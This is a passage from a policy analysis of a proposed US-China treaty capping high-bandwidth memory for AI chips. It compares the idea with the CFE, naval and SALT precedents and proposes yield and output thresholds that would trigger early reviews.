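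The CFE Treaty, which limited conventional weapons in Europe, is the best precedent for an equal ceiling that mainly constrains the side that has more. The Warsaw Pact had to give up about 40% of its tanks and NATO about 20%. But Moscow could hardly afford its army, and its alliance was already collapsing. The United States, by contrast, is rich, ahead and still accelerating. The Warsaw Pact's advantage was also mostly in numbers, while the American side has both more memory and better chips.

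The treaty covered only the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved many thousands of tanks and other weapons east of the Urals, where they did not count. An HBM ceiling that counted chips by location would have the same gap.

In all four precedents, each country could reach its limit if it chose to spend the money. The Soviet Union did not buy its missiles from NATO members, and by 1922 Japan could build battleships in its own yards. China can't do that with HBM until CXMT succeeds, because the companies that could supply it are Korean and American, and Washington controls whether they may sell to it. A Chinese allowance of 500 million GB without an export clause would be like Japan's 315,000 tons if Japan had needed an American licence for every armour plate. The precedents are evidence of what kinds of inequality governments will sign, but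 not of whether China would trust an allowance that its rival could prevent it from using.

### When the terms should reopen

CXMT could double its HBM output by improving its yield, without building or buying anything that an outsider would notice. Its yield is still only about 25%, less than half of SK Hynix's. A rise to 50% would push Chinese output in 2028 past an equal ceiling of 500 million GB. Under the converging ratio, it would raise China's cut that year from 23% to 62%. If the treaty offered no way to discuss this, Beijing's main remedy would be to leave.

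Older treaties allowed for such changes to some extent. The Washington Naval Treaty promised a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let a party exceed some limits if a country outside the treaty built enough ships to threaten it. Eight years is far too long for HBM, whose makers introduce a new generation every two or three years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let a council change the limits on AI training after the agreement took effect. The council would begin with only the United States and China so that it could change the rules quickly. An HBM treaty could do the same, with a review every year and an earlier one if any of the figures below passed its suggested threshold.

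| Figure | Recent value or forecast | What should trigger an early review |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's overall HBM yield | About 25% | 40% for two quarters, which would raise output per wafer from 404 to about 660 GB (derived) |
| HBM wafer starts in China | 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later | A quarter above or below the forecast |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | 2.7-fold in 2026, about 9-fold in 2028 | A change of half since the last review |
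| HBM delivered to China under an import clause | None yet | A shortfall of 10% in any quarter |
| AI chip memory that is not HBM | About 96 million GB at Huawei in 2026 | A doubling on either side |
| HBM bought by other countries | Roughly 600 million GB in 2026 | A doubling |

The Nvidia row would probably make a review necessary in 2027 even if everything went as forecast. That is a reason to schedule the review, since a treaty based on the 2026 figures would otherwise be out of date within a year.

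Published estimates are too rough to trigger a review automatically. Epoch AI produces quarterly figures for five companies with 90% confidence intervals, but it has to model how Nvidia's sales divide between the H100 and the H200. Estimates of Chinese output differ by much more. AI Frontiers guessed that China could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips with eight stacks each. Those chips would need 4.8 million stacks, so "dies" must mean whole stacks. At 16 to 24 GB each, 4.8 million stacks would hold 77 to 115 million GB, roughly three to four times the 30 million implied by Epoch AI's figures for CXMT and XMC (derived). CXMT's late start is good reason to doubt even the lower number. The two governments would need declared figures that inspectors could check, but they could use public estimates to decide where to look.

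How the review uses a figure affects whether anyone reports it honestly. If a yield above 40% automatically lowered China's allowance, CXMT would report 39%, and if it raised the allowance, CXMT might report 41%. It is safer if exceeding a yield threshold triggers only a meeting and compliance depends on finished gigabytes, which inspectors can count without knowing how many dies failed.

The treaty also needs a rule for a review that ends without agreement. When SALT I expired in October 1977 with no successor in force, both governments said they would keep to its limits while they negotiated. HBM negotiators could agree in advance that the last agreed allowances would stay in force for another year. CXMT's wafers take about five months to become finished chips, so if a country began expanding production on the day the talks failed, it could not legally install the extra memory for roughly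 the second half of that year, and inspectors would have time to find it.
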